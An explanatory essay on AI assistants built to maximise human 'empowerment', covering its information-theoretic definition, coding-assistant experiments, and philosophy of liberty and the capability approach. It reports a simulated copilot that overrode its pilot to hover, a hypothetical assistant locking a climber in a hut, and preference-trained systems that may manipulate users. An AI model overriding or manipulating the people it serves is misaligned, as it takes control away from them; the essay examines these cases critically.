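# Freedom, capability and autonomy as grounds for AI that empowers people

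## What is an AI that aims to empower people, and what has freedom to do with it?

An empowering AI is an assistant that aims to increase what a person can bring about. Most assistants try to produce an outcome the person wants, which they either request or the system infers from their past behaviour. Over the past decade, a smaller group of researchers has tried designing assistants that expand the range of outcomes a person can reach and leave the choice to them. This is goal-agnostic assistance, in which a system helps a person without knowing or inferring what they want.

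The design comes partly from information theory. Its defenders also appeal to liberty, personal autonomy, and the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Whether those ideas support the design depends on what freedom means in each of them and why it matters.

### Why not work out what the person wants?

The usual mathematical model of helping is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is and the machine learns about it through their interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that this model assumes a true utility function exists and that behaviour reveals it, and they cite research that casts doubt on both assumptions. People's goals change, and different goals can explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks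 past a café every morning may dislike coffee, be saving money or be late.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes a practical problem with coding assistants. An assistant proposes a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then spends time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask questions first, but that interrupts people. Developers could train it on human ratings, but ratings are expensive, and the paper cites work suggesting that systems optimised for learned preferences may manipulate people.

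Some writers on AI safety forums add a moral reason to build AI that empowers people. They argue that an assistant that interprets people's wishes will sometimes overrule them for their own good, which is paternalism. If powerful systems all shared the same interpretation, the values behind it could become very hard to change, a danger these writers call value lock-in. An assistant that only adds options seems neutral about how people should live, but at least one defender admits that trying to preserve meaningful choice already requires some view of which choices are meaningful.

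### Empowerment in bits

A machine that aims to increase what a person can bring about needs a way to put a number on it. Most of this research uses the measure proposed in *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire. It is a general measure of an agent's control over what it perceives. The researchers wanted a utility function that would suit any organism or robot, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. They did not have assistants in mind. They thought that bacteria, chimpanzees and people all strive for situations with more options. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities.

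Counting the available actions would be the simplest way to measure this, and it fails. Different actions can have the same result: if only the visible page matters, it makes no difference which hand turns it. One action can also have different results on different occasions. So Klyubin and colleagues treated acting as a kind of signalling. The agent's actions are the message sent, and what its sensors register some steps later is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the later reading could carry about the actions:

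$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor's state $n$ steps later. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences. $I$ is mutual information, which is how much learning the action sequence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and four equally likely outcomes have two bits of it because $\log_2 4 = 2$.

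Suppose a person stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If the person picks each door with probability one quarter, an onlooker who has not seen the choice is two bits uncertain about the room. Learning which door the person picked removes all of that uncertainty. No other way of picking does better, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same room, the onlooker knows the room in advance, and empowerment is 0 bits even though the person still has four doors to open. In the mathematics of *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), capacity likewise falls to zero when every action leads to the same next state.

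A third hallway shows the difference between control and variety. Each door leads to a random one of the four rooms each time it is opened. The person could end up in any of them, so the initial uncertainty is two bits. Knowing which door they chose still leaves two bits, and two minus two is again zero.

When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states. That number grows with the horizon. If each of the four rooms has four further doors to new rooms, a person who takes two steps can reach sixteen places, so their empowerment is 4 bits.

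Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who always takes the first door out of habit still has 2 bits of empowerment in the first hallway. Researchers also compute effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information calculated from the agent's actual behavior, and it is zero for this person.

The original measure also counts only what the agent can perceive. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, you can make a neuron in your brain fire without noticing, and that influence adds nothing to your empowerment. Work on assistants has mostly replaced what the agent senses with the state of the surrounding world, but the later versions still don't measure what an outcome is worth. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect.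 Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful in the ordinary sense. This may be harmless in a hypothesis about evolution, but it is much more awkward when the measure is supposed to track what is good for a person.

### From an agent's own motive to an assistant's objective

In the 2005 work the agent raises its own empowerment. An assistant has to raise somebody else's, which was at first hard to compute. Du and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that avoided the exact calculation. According to Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the method simulated random behaviour from a given situation and used the spread of the end states as a stand-in for empowerment. Du and colleagues also ran into a problem that has persisted since. They gave the pilots of a simulated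 lunar lander an automatic copilot, and when they put too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The craft could still go almost anywhere from the air, and landing would have used up those options, but the pilot wanted to land.

Myers and colleagues moved to effective empowerment in 2024 and estimated it with contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish futures that followed an action from futures that did not. According to Ellis and colleagues, these experiments typically used simple grid worlds or settings that resemble video games.

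Ellis and colleagues then applied the objective to language models that help people write code. Much of a program is boilerplate, code that almost any programmer would write at that point. While a person types it, their actions are easy to predict and so carry little information about how the program will turn out. An assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the program could continue in several ways.

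To teach this, the researchers took programs that people had written and cut each one off at a random point. A language model $\hat\pi$ then estimated how probable the real continuation was, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept the longest continuation whose improbability stayed under a chosen threshold $\eta$:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

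They trained the assistant to produce exactly those stretches. The method doesn't require ratings or a guess about what a particular programmer is trying to build.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with a second language model playing the programmer. On difficult coding problems, the simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant given ordinary supervised training. In a subsequent study with 18 people, participants preferred the new assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time, accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions.

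These results are decent evidence that a system can be useful without a model of the individual's goals, but weaker evidence for empowerment itself. The sample was only eighteen people, and programming is one kind of work. Training used predictability, which Ellis and colleagues connect to empowerment through an approximate upper bound that holds under certain assumptions. Participants may just have liked an assistant that stopped at a good point. An estimate of what programmers usually write next also includes some knowledge of human purposes, even if it concerns programmers in general and not the individual user.

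### Liberty, capability, autonomy

Philosophers have long argued about what it means to have options, and whether having them amounts to being free. Much of the modern discussion starts from Isaiah Berlin's 1958 essay, which separated two concepts of liberty. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles to action, usually obstacles that other people put there. Positive liberty is being in control of one's own life and able to realise one's own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, last revised June 2026) gives the example of a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. No police block the other roads, but she is a smoker desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, and the detour will probably make her miss the train to an appointment she cares about very much. She is free in the negative sense but not in the positive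 sense, because a craving she would rather be rid of determines her route. Berlin thought that the positive concept could serve as a pretext for coercion.

Berlin describes negative liberty as a matter of how many doors are open, and the four-door hallway is close to a literal version of that image. Defenders of negative liberty usually deny that a person's freedom depends on what the person happens to want. If it did, a slave could become free by learning to want nothing that the master forbids. So they define freedom as not being prevented from doing anything one *might* desire to do. Heitzig and Potham describe their aim in nearly the same terms, relating human power to the capability to bring about any conditions that a person might happen to desire. But the philosophers were defining freedom, not advising a helper on what to do with another person's freedom.

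The capability approach judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be, rather than by what they own. Sen's example, which *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) cites, is of two people who have the same income but can do different things with it because one of them is disabled. Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at functionings, the things a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, and at capabilities, the real opportunities to achieve them. Nussbaum, in a passage that *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes, calls capabilities substantial freedoms, which people may choose to exercise or not. She also thinks that certain capabilities are central, so her account does more than count the options a person has. As *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her, nobody can remove one of these from the list without violating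 human dignity.

Autonomy means governing one's own life by values and decisions that are one's own, so it concerns the person choosing as well as the options available. The philosopher John Christman ties it to how a person's desires form, whatever their content. On his account, a woman who conforms to a strict religious community is free in the positive sense if she knew of reasonable alternatives, could really have taken them and weighed them rationally. She is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform. This matters for AI assistants because a system could give someone more options while shaping what they want.

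### Where the two literatures meet

Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers open with the claim that several ethical grounds support a duty to empower others, especially people with little power. They cite Sen for the consequentialist defence, based on results, and Nussbaum for a defence from virtue ethics, based on character. They also say the capability approach inspired their measure of power, which, unlike Klyubin's, depends on how many possible goals a person can attain and how reliably.

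Heitzig and Potham borrow only part of the capability approach. They decline to give a machine a list of fundamental capabilities, because such a list is difficult to compile and the machine would need a deep grasp of meaning to apply it. They prefer to rely on what they call structural information, meaning which states the world can be in, which actions people have, and where those actions lead. Their design therefore adopts Sen's premise that real opportunity matters, but mostly leaves out his and Nussbaum's question about *which* opportunities matter. They also spend only one sentence on the duty to empower others, and such a duty does not by itself imply that a machine's whole objective should be the growth of human power. However, they present the sufficiency of a completely goal-agnostic approach as a working hypothesis and ask for independent attempts to disprove it.

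### The argument in three steps

Put together, the case from freedom to an empowering AI runs like this:

1. Freedom is valuable apart from what the person chooses.
2. Freedom is the range of outcomes that a person can reach.
3. So an assistant that does not know a person's goals should enlarge that range.

The case for AI that empowers people can also be made without appealing to the value of freedom. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) cites a result by Turner and colleagues suggesting that most possible reward functions favour keeping future choices open. An assistant that knows nothing about a person's goals could then give them options as an all-purpose means, much as one gives money to a stranger. But on this view options are worth only what the person eventually does with them, and they lose their value once the person is ready to settle on one. The appeal to freedom is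 supposed to add a reason to care about options that nobody will ever use.

Some liberals reject that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls think that freedom is not valuable as such, and that calls for more liberty are shorthand for particular liberties that matter because of other values. If they are right, an assistant that adds an option does something worthwhile only if the option is of the right kind. Certain libertarians and liberal egalitarians hold instead that freedom is valuable in itself and that more of it is better, other things being equal. But even someone who values having options may want fewer of them at some point. Heitzig and Potham model a person who makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. Their assistant would stop adding options at a point where an assistant that maximised Klyubin's measure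 would continue.

There are several objections to defining freedom as the range of outcomes a person can reach. Many defenders of negative liberty say that only other people can make someone unfree, so a snowdrift against the door takes away an ability but not freedom. Theorists of positive liberty object that the smoker was unfree despite having a wide range. Republican philosophers, who equate freedom with the absence of domination, argue that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, even if her range is large, because the master could restrict it at any time. Those who accept the definition still have to decide how to tell outcomes apart and whether trivial ones count as much as important ones. Anyone who puts a number on the range answers both questions, if only by default.

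Someone could accept both premises and still doubt the conclusion, partly because of how it translates freedom into bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant which maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might hold to one that would let the person attain all of those goals. For example, a panel of ten switches that control ten indicator lamps has 1,024 settings and scores 10 bits, while the hallway with four useful rooms scores 2. The premises were about freedom, and it is hard to believe that anyone who valued freedom would choose the panel.

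Empowering one person can also disempower others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies an assistant that serves a single user while bystanders with their own aims share the environment, and measures how much influence the bystanders lose compared with a reference policy. Even if it is good to enlarge a person's freedom, the argument for doing so doesn't address who loses as a result.

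The argument also assumes that the assistant does not know what the person wants. An assistant that has read someone's calendar and last hundred messages knows a fair amount about their goals, and it is not obvious that it should act as if it didn't. Heitzig and Potham sketch a compromise in which the system starts with equal weight on every possible goal and shifts the weight as evidence comes in. If it never shifts the weight, it is a purely empowering agent, and the faster it learns, the closer it comes to an ordinary assistant. If freedom matters only because we do not know what people want, the system should learn as fast as the evidence allows. A defender of slower learning needs a strong form of the first premise, in which the person's unused options are worth keeping even when the assistant is fairly sure which option the person will take.

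## Is a person who is unable also unfree?

Suppose a woman cannot leave her house because a neighbour has locked her in, and a man cannot leave his because snow has drifted against the door. Philosophers of liberty agree that the woman is unfree to leave, but they disagree about the man. The case for an empowering AI implies that he is unfree too, because it treats freedom as the range of outcomes a person can reach, and that range is the same for both.

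### Why the neighbour might matter

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) counts only obstacles that come from other people as limits on freedom. Berlin thinks it would be eccentric to say that someone is enslaved or coerced because he cannot jump ten feet into the air, or cannot read because he is blind. Poverty is a harder case, because someone who cannot afford a loaf of bread seems no freer to have it than if the law forbade it. Berlin replies that if poverty were a kind of disease, as lameness is, we would not naturally call it a lack of freedom. We call it that because we believe other people have arranged things so that some have enough money and others do not. So for Berlin, whether a poor person is unfree depends on a theory of what causes poverty.

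He ties coercion to deliberate interference, but a little later he allows, not quite consistently, that others can oppress me without intending to frustrate my wishes. Later defenders of negative liberty disagree about whether the interference must be deliberate.

*Bivalent Social Freedom* (Huseynli, 2023) suggests that it matters whether other people caused an obstacle. At a friend's trial, Huseynli could not shake his friend's hand because the friend stood a few metres away in a cage of iron or glass. He felt that something would have been wrong with this, at least to some degree, even if his friend had been guilty. He also compares a driver held up by striking workers with a driver stopped by a landslide. Neither can get through, but there seems to be a moral difference between the two cases. Huseynli finds support in ordinary language, which has no special word for being unable to climb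 a mountain because of a fear of heights or having no legs, but has the word "unfree" for when somebody prevents you from climbing it.

The argument from language is suggestive but weak, because people also talk about freedom from hunger and disease, and they don't always have a culprit in mind.

### One formula for both sides

The American philosopher Gerald MacCallum offered a way to state the disagreement without arguing about the word. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, holds that every intelligible claim about a person's freedom has the same form:

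$$x \text{ is (or is not) free from } y \text{ to do or become } z$$

Here $x$ is an agent, $y$ is a constraint or barrier, and $z$ is something the agent might do or become. Speakers often leave one of these out, and we have to supply it from the context. Someone who says that Smith is free to leave the country may mean only that no law stops him, even if he can't pay for his passage or has a job that keeps him at home. Whether the claim is true depends on which of these obstacles the speaker meant.

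MacCallum applies the formula to Franklin Roosevelt's phrase "freedom from hunger", which seems to have no $z$. Roosevelt surely did not mean that a free world would have to feed dieters, who may welcome the feeling of hunger, or hunger strikers, who have chosen to go without food. On MacCallum's reading, Roosevelt wanted a world in which no agricultural, economic or political conditions stop people from getting enough food when they try to. The hungry person is $x$, those conditions are $y$, and getting enough food is $z$.

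Skinner says in *A Third Concept of Liberty* that this article is largely responsible for the widespread belief that a single formula can cover everything we say about freedom. The formula shows where the dispute about the two houses lies. Everyone agrees on who the agents are and what they want to do, but they disagree about whether a snowdrift can be a $y$.

MacCallum's formula does not settle whether a natural obstacle, such as a snowdrift, makes a person unfree, but he does give the reasoning of those who think it does. On their view, if we care about how social and economic policies increase or relieve human misery, whether human arrangements can remove a difficulty, and what would have to be given up to remove it, matter more than who or what created it. He does not endorse this view, but he does not find it inherently unreasonable.

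This view is also narrower than one that counts every inability as a lack of freedom. The man trapped by snow is unfree to leave because someone with a shovel could clear it. His inability to jump ten feet into the air is not a lack of freedom, because no arrangement yet devised would let him do it. One odd result is that new technology could make people unfree. Once a treatment exists for a previously untreatable condition, people who cannot get the treatment face a removable obstacle, so on this view they lack a freedom they did not lack before. That may be less odd than it sounds, since people do seem to have a stronger complaint about a disease when somebody could cure it.

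### Which obstacles count?

Those who think only other people can make someone unfree need a test for which obstacles count as other people's doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tests. On the causal view, I am unfree whenever another person's action causes my inability. On the moral responsibility view, I am unfree only if we can hold the person who created the obstacle morally responsible for it.

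Suppose the neighbour was locking up for the owners, knocked on every door, heard nothing, and reasonably concluded that the house was empty. On the causal view, the woman inside is unfree. On the responsibility view, we first have to decide whether he should have checked more carefully. An advantage of the causal view is that people with different moral beliefs can agree about who is unfree, provided they agree about what caused what. Huseynli has more recently argued that the two views may converge if being responsible means only that others can ask you to answer for what you did. Others can ask the neighbour to explain himself, even if he has a good explanation and nobody blames him.

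Friedrich Hayek, the economist and defender of free markets, held that people are unfree only when others intentionally create the obstacle. On this view a recession makes nobody unfree, however many options it closes, because nobody intended it. Hillel Steiner, a libertarian with some egalitarian conclusions, thinks other people can make you unfree to do something without meaning to, but only by making it physically impossible. A robber who demands your money or your life does not make you unfree to refuse, because you still can, but he does make you unfree if he shoots you, because you can then do nothing.

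Omissions are harder to classify. If a neighbour could clear the man's doorway in five minutes and chooses not to, Steiner and the philosopher Matthew Kramer think that this does not make the man unfree. David Miller and others think that some omissions do make people unfree, especially when the person who fails to act is responsible for the result or could easily have removed the obstacle.

Kramer holds that only other people can make someone *unfree*, but in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010) he also holds that a person is free to do something if and only if it is possible for them to do it. The man behind the snowdrift is therefore neither free nor unfree to leave. Steiner thinks a person is always one or the other, so on his view the man remains free to leave a house he cannot get out of.

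Other philosophers, including Sen and G. A. Cohen, reject the distinction and treat every inability as a lack of freedom. They argue that nobody has given a principled reason for separating the two, and that separating them makes natural disadvantages look less important than social ones. Philippe Van Parijs, known for his defence of basic income, agrees.

| | A neighbour locks the door | Snow blocks the door | Snow blocks it, and a neighbour who could easily clear it won't |
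|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner | unfree | free | free |
| Kramer | unfree | neither | neither |
| Miller | unfree | not unfree | unfree, if the neighbour is responsible |
| Sen, Van Parijs | unfree | unfree | unfree |

### Does it matter what we call it?

The economist Frank Knight thought the disagreement was partly a misuse of words. When an ordinary citizen cannot afford to buy something, he wrote, we should call this "a deprivation of power", not of freedom. He still thought the deprivation mattered, and elsewhere he criticised utilitarians for forgetting that freedom to do something is meaningless to a person who lacks the means to do it.

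Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, accepts up to a point that real opportunity can be called "power" rather than "freedom". The choice of word may not matter if we give "power" all the importance that real opportunity deserves. But Sen adds that freedom appeals to people partly because they believe the word describes what a person is actually free to do, so it is not entirely fair to define freedom narrowly and still rely on that appeal.

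The same complaint applies in the other direction. Part of the appeal of freedom comes from our anger at jailers and censors. Someone who defines freedom as ability, and so counts the snowdrift as a limit on freedom, should not assume that every lost ability deserves the same anger. This matters for the argument from freedom to an empowering AI, because people who accept its first premise, that freedom is valuable apart from what a person chooses, may be thinking mainly of interference by others.

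Sen's main argument against relying on negative freedom alone is about famine. He directs it at the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose theory of justice consists largely of rights against interference, including rights to own and transfer property. Sen points out that terrible famines can happen in a society that respects all of these rights. Many major modern famines occurred when food was about as plentiful as usual, and some when supplies were at a peak. Particular groups, such as landless labourers, fishermen and herders, starved because they could no longer get food through work or exchange, which could happen without anyone violating their rights.

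This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks negative freedom is all that matters. It is less effective against Berlin, who thought governments had urgent obligations to relieve poverty and improve health, but based these obligations on values other than liberty. He can agree that the labourers suffered a catastrophe but deny that it was a loss of freedom.

### Money as permission

Cohen replies to Berlin without redefining freedom. *Freedom and Money* begins with an argument that Cohen attributes to the political right. Its premise is that only interference by other people reduces freedom, and a lack of means does not. People without money lack means, but nobody is interfering with them. The argument concludes that poverty does not make them less free, and that if the main job of government is to protect freedom, relieving poverty is not part of that job. Berlin and Rawls rejected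 the conclusion about government but accepted that poverty does not reduce freedom.

The usual left-wing response is that nobody is free to do what they cannot do. Cohen sets this aside and accepts, for the sake of argument, that only interference makes a person unfree, but he argues that poor people do suffer interference. Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister in Glasgow but cannot afford the fare. She is physically able to board the train, but the conductor would put her off. If she walked out of a department store with a sweater she hadn't paid for, someone would stop her on the pavement. These people would leave her alone if she paid. Cohen also argues that an airline that turns away a passenger without a ticket interferes with her just as the state does when it turns away a passenger without a passport.

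Neither a rich woman nor a poor woman is free to take the sweater without paying, but the rich woman can pay, so only she is free to take it.

Cohen's argument also implies that the labourers in Sen's famine suffer interference. If there is food in the market that they cannot buy, the owners, and eventually the police, will stop them from taking it. Nozick's theory does not count this as a violation of the labourers' rights, because it entitles owners to keep others away from their property. A society can therefore respect every negative right that Nozick recognises and still leave people with very little negative freedom. In a famine where the crops fail and there is nothing to buy, by contrast, people go hungry without anyone keeping food from them.

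That is also the limit of Cohen's argument. It treats much of poverty as more like the locked door than the snowdrift, because other people would stop poor people from doing much of what they cannot do. Illness, disability and bad weather remain like the snowdrift. Cohen says the same about illness and ignorance, though he argues separately that a lack of means also reduces freedom.

Van Parijs's concept of real freedom covers both lack of money and lack of ability. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), people have formal freedom when they own themselves and live under a system that enforces their rights. They have real freedom when they also have the means to do whatever they might want to do. The woman who cannot pay the fare is formally free to go to Glasgow but lacks the real freedom to go. The same is true of a man who could pay but cannot get out of his front door.

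### The view that empowerment takes

Suppose the woman and the man could each reliably get to any of four places to spend the day, including home. Considering only where they could go, each had 2 bits of empowerment. Once something blocks the door, each can reach only one place and has 0 bits. The formula uses only the probabilities that link a person's actions to later states of the world, so it doesn't include who blocked the door, or why.

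In MacCallum's terms, empowerment has an $x$ and a $z$ but no $y$. Huseynli, following the political theorist Peter Morriss, argues that the $y$ distinguishes freedom from ability. To describe an ability we need only a person and something they can do, but to describe a freedom we also need to say what might have prevented them. So a designer who uses empowerment to measure freedom has adopted the ability view, probably without meaning to take a position. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure, the individual power metric, also treats the two houses alike. Many economists and philosophers who try to measure freedom leave out the constraint too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

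The strict negative view of freedom would require an assistant not to lock anyone in. If freedom consists of constraints on how we may treat each other, as it does for Nozick, it gives the assistant no reason to open a door that somebody else has locked or to clear snow that blocks the way out.

Sen finds a tension in this position, because if it matters that people are not locked in, it is hard to see why we should do nothing when someone locks them in. He thinks we should count the value of negative freedom when we judge the consequences of our actions, so that protecting it can require us to act. An assistant that took this advice would have a reason to fetch a key for the woman. If it also accepted Cohen's argument, it would have a reason to help the traveller find a fare she could afford, since that removes an interference. Freedom would still give it no reason to fetch a shovel for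 the man, unless it accepted that it can make someone unfree by failing to remove an easily removable obstacle, as it would if it had a shovel and left him there.

A defender of negative liberty can say that the assistant should clear the snow because it would be good for the man, but that reason depends on how much getting out matters to him. He may be happy to stay at home, or he may have a hospital appointment. A goal-agnostic assistant is supposed to help without knowing which, and one justification for this was that helping increases his freedom. If clearing the snow does not increase his freedom, that justification covers only removing obstacles made by other people, which is a much smaller part of what such an assistant would do.

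### Is there something especially bad about interference?

Sen takes a position between the two sides. He thinks what matters overall is what people can do and be, but that it is "especially obnoxious" when one person deliberately violates another's freedom. Such a violation may deserve special attention even when people's overall freedom is much the same. He wants both the woman and the man to be able to leave, but he thinks the woman has an additional complaint.

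If an assistant has time to open only one door, the aim of empowerment gives it no reason to prefer either person, while Sen's view favours the woman because her neighbour confined her. It is not obvious that Sen's view is right here. Both people lose a day, and if the man had slightly more to gain from going out, it would seem strange to leave him there because no one had wronged him. Part of our sympathy for the woman may come from a fear that her neighbour will do it again. An assistant that aims to empower people can take that into account as a risk to her future options, if it looks far enough ahead.

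The special disvalue is more convincing when the assistant itself would be interfering. Imagine that it controls the door of a mountain hut, and the climber inside intends to set out in a storm that might kill her. Locking the door takes away some of her options tonight, but an assistant that adds up all the options she can expect to have over the coming years may find that locking her in increases the total. The copilot that hovered instead of letting its pilot land made a similar trade on a small scale. An exact measure does count the interference, since she can no longer get out, but only as a loss of a certain size, which a large enough gain later on will outweigh. If Sen is right, she has a complaint about what the assistant did, apart from how many options she ends up with. On Sen's account, saving her life might still be a good enough reason to lock the door, but the interference would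 count against doing so.

Interference can also leave a person's options unchanged. Suppose the neighbour locks the man's door while snow is still blocking it. The man could not get out before and still cannot. A measure that looks several days ahead will register the lock, because the snow will melt, but this does not help when the inability is permanent. Cohen describes a paralysed man who cannot walk across a square. In one sense he is free to cross it, because nobody would stop him if he could walk. If the council now forbids him in particular to walk across, he can do exactly what he could do before, but he still has good reason to object. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that leaving other people unobstructed is part of treating them with respect. If so, the value of non-interference does not depend entirely on what we are able to do, and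 no measure of what we are able to do will capture it.

A designer could add a penalty for interference to the assistant's objective, but the assistant would then need to know who was responsible for each obstacle. For its own actions, it could use a version of the causal test and compare what people can do with what they could have done had it done nothing. This test suits a design that tries to avoid moral judgements, but it would also penalise the assistant for accidents, whereas Sen is concerned with deliberate violations. The designer would also have to choose the size of the penalty. With no penalty, the assistant would treat a door it had locked the same as an obstacle caused by the weather. With a very large one, it would let the climber walk out into the storm whatever the risk. Sen does not say how much weight interference should have, and we cannot work it out by counting the outcomes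 the climber can reach.

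## What does the capability approach ask us to expand?

Sen wants both the woman behind the locked door and the man behind the snowdrift to be able to leave. An assistant that increases what people can bring about therefore looks like a direct application of his view, although he does not think every increase matters. Some philosophers who work with his ideas also doubt that options are all we should care about.

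### One bicycle, three people

Sen looks past income and possessions because people differ greatly in what they can get out of them. Someone with a larger body or a faster metabolism needs more food to be equally well nourished. Countries differ too. In 1984, according to Sen, South Africa's income per head was about seven times that of Sri Lanka or China, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. He credits much of the two poorer countries' success to public provision of food and health care.

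Asking people how satisfied they are does not solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes a person without legs who happens to find a bicycle delightful but still has no transport.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chitra are given identical bicycles. They live in similar villages, and each has young children and a job offer in the next town. The only bus back arrives in the evening, so without a bicycle each can take the job or be at home when school ends, but not both. Ana rides well and the road is good, so with the bicycle she can do both. Ben has lost the use of his legs, so the bicycle doesn't help him. Chitra rides as well as Ana, but men in her village attack women who cycle.

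In Sen's terms, the bicycle is a resource, and holding the job and being at home after school are functionings. Conversion factors determine how much of a functioning someone gets out of a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts them into personal factors, such as Ben's legs; social factors, such as how Chitra's neighbours treat women; and environmental factors, such as the state of the road. A person's capability set is every combination of functionings open to them.

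London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put this into symbols, building on Sen's notation:

$$b = f(x;\, s, c)$$

Here $x$ is a list of the person's resources, $c$ describes the person, and $s$ describes the society, including its roads and its norms. $f$ is one way of using the resources, such as riding the bicycle instead of leaving it in the shed. The result, $b$, is a list of functionings. The capability set contains every $b$ that some choice of resources and use would produce:

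$$Q = \{\, b : b = f(x;\, s, c) \ \text{for some } f \in F \text{ and some } x \in X \,\}$$

$X$ contains the bundles of resources the person could get, and $F$ contains the ways they could use them. Ana chooses $x$ and $f$. She cannot choose $c$ or $s$ on the day, but over the years she might change both by learning a skill or campaigning for a better road. London and Heidari added $s$ themselves to make social conditions explicit.

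We can write Ana's functionings as a pair, where the first entry is 1 if she holds the job and the second is 1 if she is home after school. Before the bicycle, her capability set was {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}, and now it also contains (1,1). Ben's set has not changed. Chitra could also get to work and back in time, but only at the risk of being attacked. Her functionings therefore need a third entry for physical safety, which would be 0 in the new combination.

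Combinations of opportunities matter because a person may be able to do either of two things but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could hold a job or look after her children, but could not do the two together. Checking each opportunity separately would miss this limit.

### Which doings and beings count?

Sen usually says that capabilities are freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value". "Value" means that people's own views about how to live count, so we can't infer a person's well-being from their income. "Reason" means that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Someone may value smoking, for example, or rate their life highly while destitute. Sen wants people to scrutinize their values, including through public discussion, and to count those that survive.

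It is not clear what role scrutiny plays in determining what a person has reason to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three interpretations, which Khader and Kosko distinguished in 2019. On the first, a man who wants to spend his evenings gambling has reason to value this if he has thought about it and concluded that it is valuable. On the second, he has reason to value it if he *would* value it after proper reflection or public deliberation, even if he has never reflected on it. On the third, he has reason to value it only if it is objectively valuable, whatever he thinks. An assistant following the first interpretation could ask him. Under the second, it would have to predict the result of reflection or deliberation that never took place, and under the third, it would not need to consult him.

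On any of these interpretations, most trivial options don't count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder with the option to vote. It also gives Sen's example of a government eradicating malaria from a region, which increases people's capability without increasing their number of options. They lose the option of living in a malarial area, but they are freer to lead lives they value. This is a good objection to simply counting options, but a measure that looks years ahead would probably also detect the gain, because people without malaria can do more.

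Some capabilities are harmful. A husband may have the capability to beat his wife, and a researcher studying domestic violence would want to know whether he has it. For this reason, some theorists define capabilities neutrally, as anything a person is free to do or be, and select the relevant ones afterwards. They point out that even the choice between washing powders could matter if one brand turned out to damage health. Under this definition, anyone deciding which capabilities to expand still has to select among them.

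Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities, while Sen leaves the selection to the people concerned, through public reasoning and democratic procedures. He does not expect them to agree on everything. Suppose four people give literacy a weight of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 relative to health, and must choose between a programme that provides two units of health and one of literacy and another that provides one of health and two of literacy. If $w$ is the weight on literacy, the first is worth $2 + w$ and the second $1 + 2w$, so the first is better whenever $w$ is below 1. All four people therefore prefer the first programme, even though they disagree about $w$. If their weights favoured different programmes, Sen's method might give no answer.

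### Whose good, and by what process?

Sen also distinguishes two kinds of freedom. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve one's own well-being, for example by being well nourished. Agency freedom is the freedom to pursue whatever goals one values, including goals that make one worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who abandons a promising career to fight for global justice, which means travelling to dangerous places without a steady income. Her well-being suffers, but she values being free to make that choice.

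This is awkward for an assistant that tries to keep a person's options as wide as possible. A participant in a discussion of empowerment on an AI safety forum gave the example of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree as part of a protest, deliberately leaving themselves able to do almost nothing while they are tied up. An assistant that valued their agency would help tie them to the tree, but one that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to prevent it, unless it expected the protest to give them more influence later.

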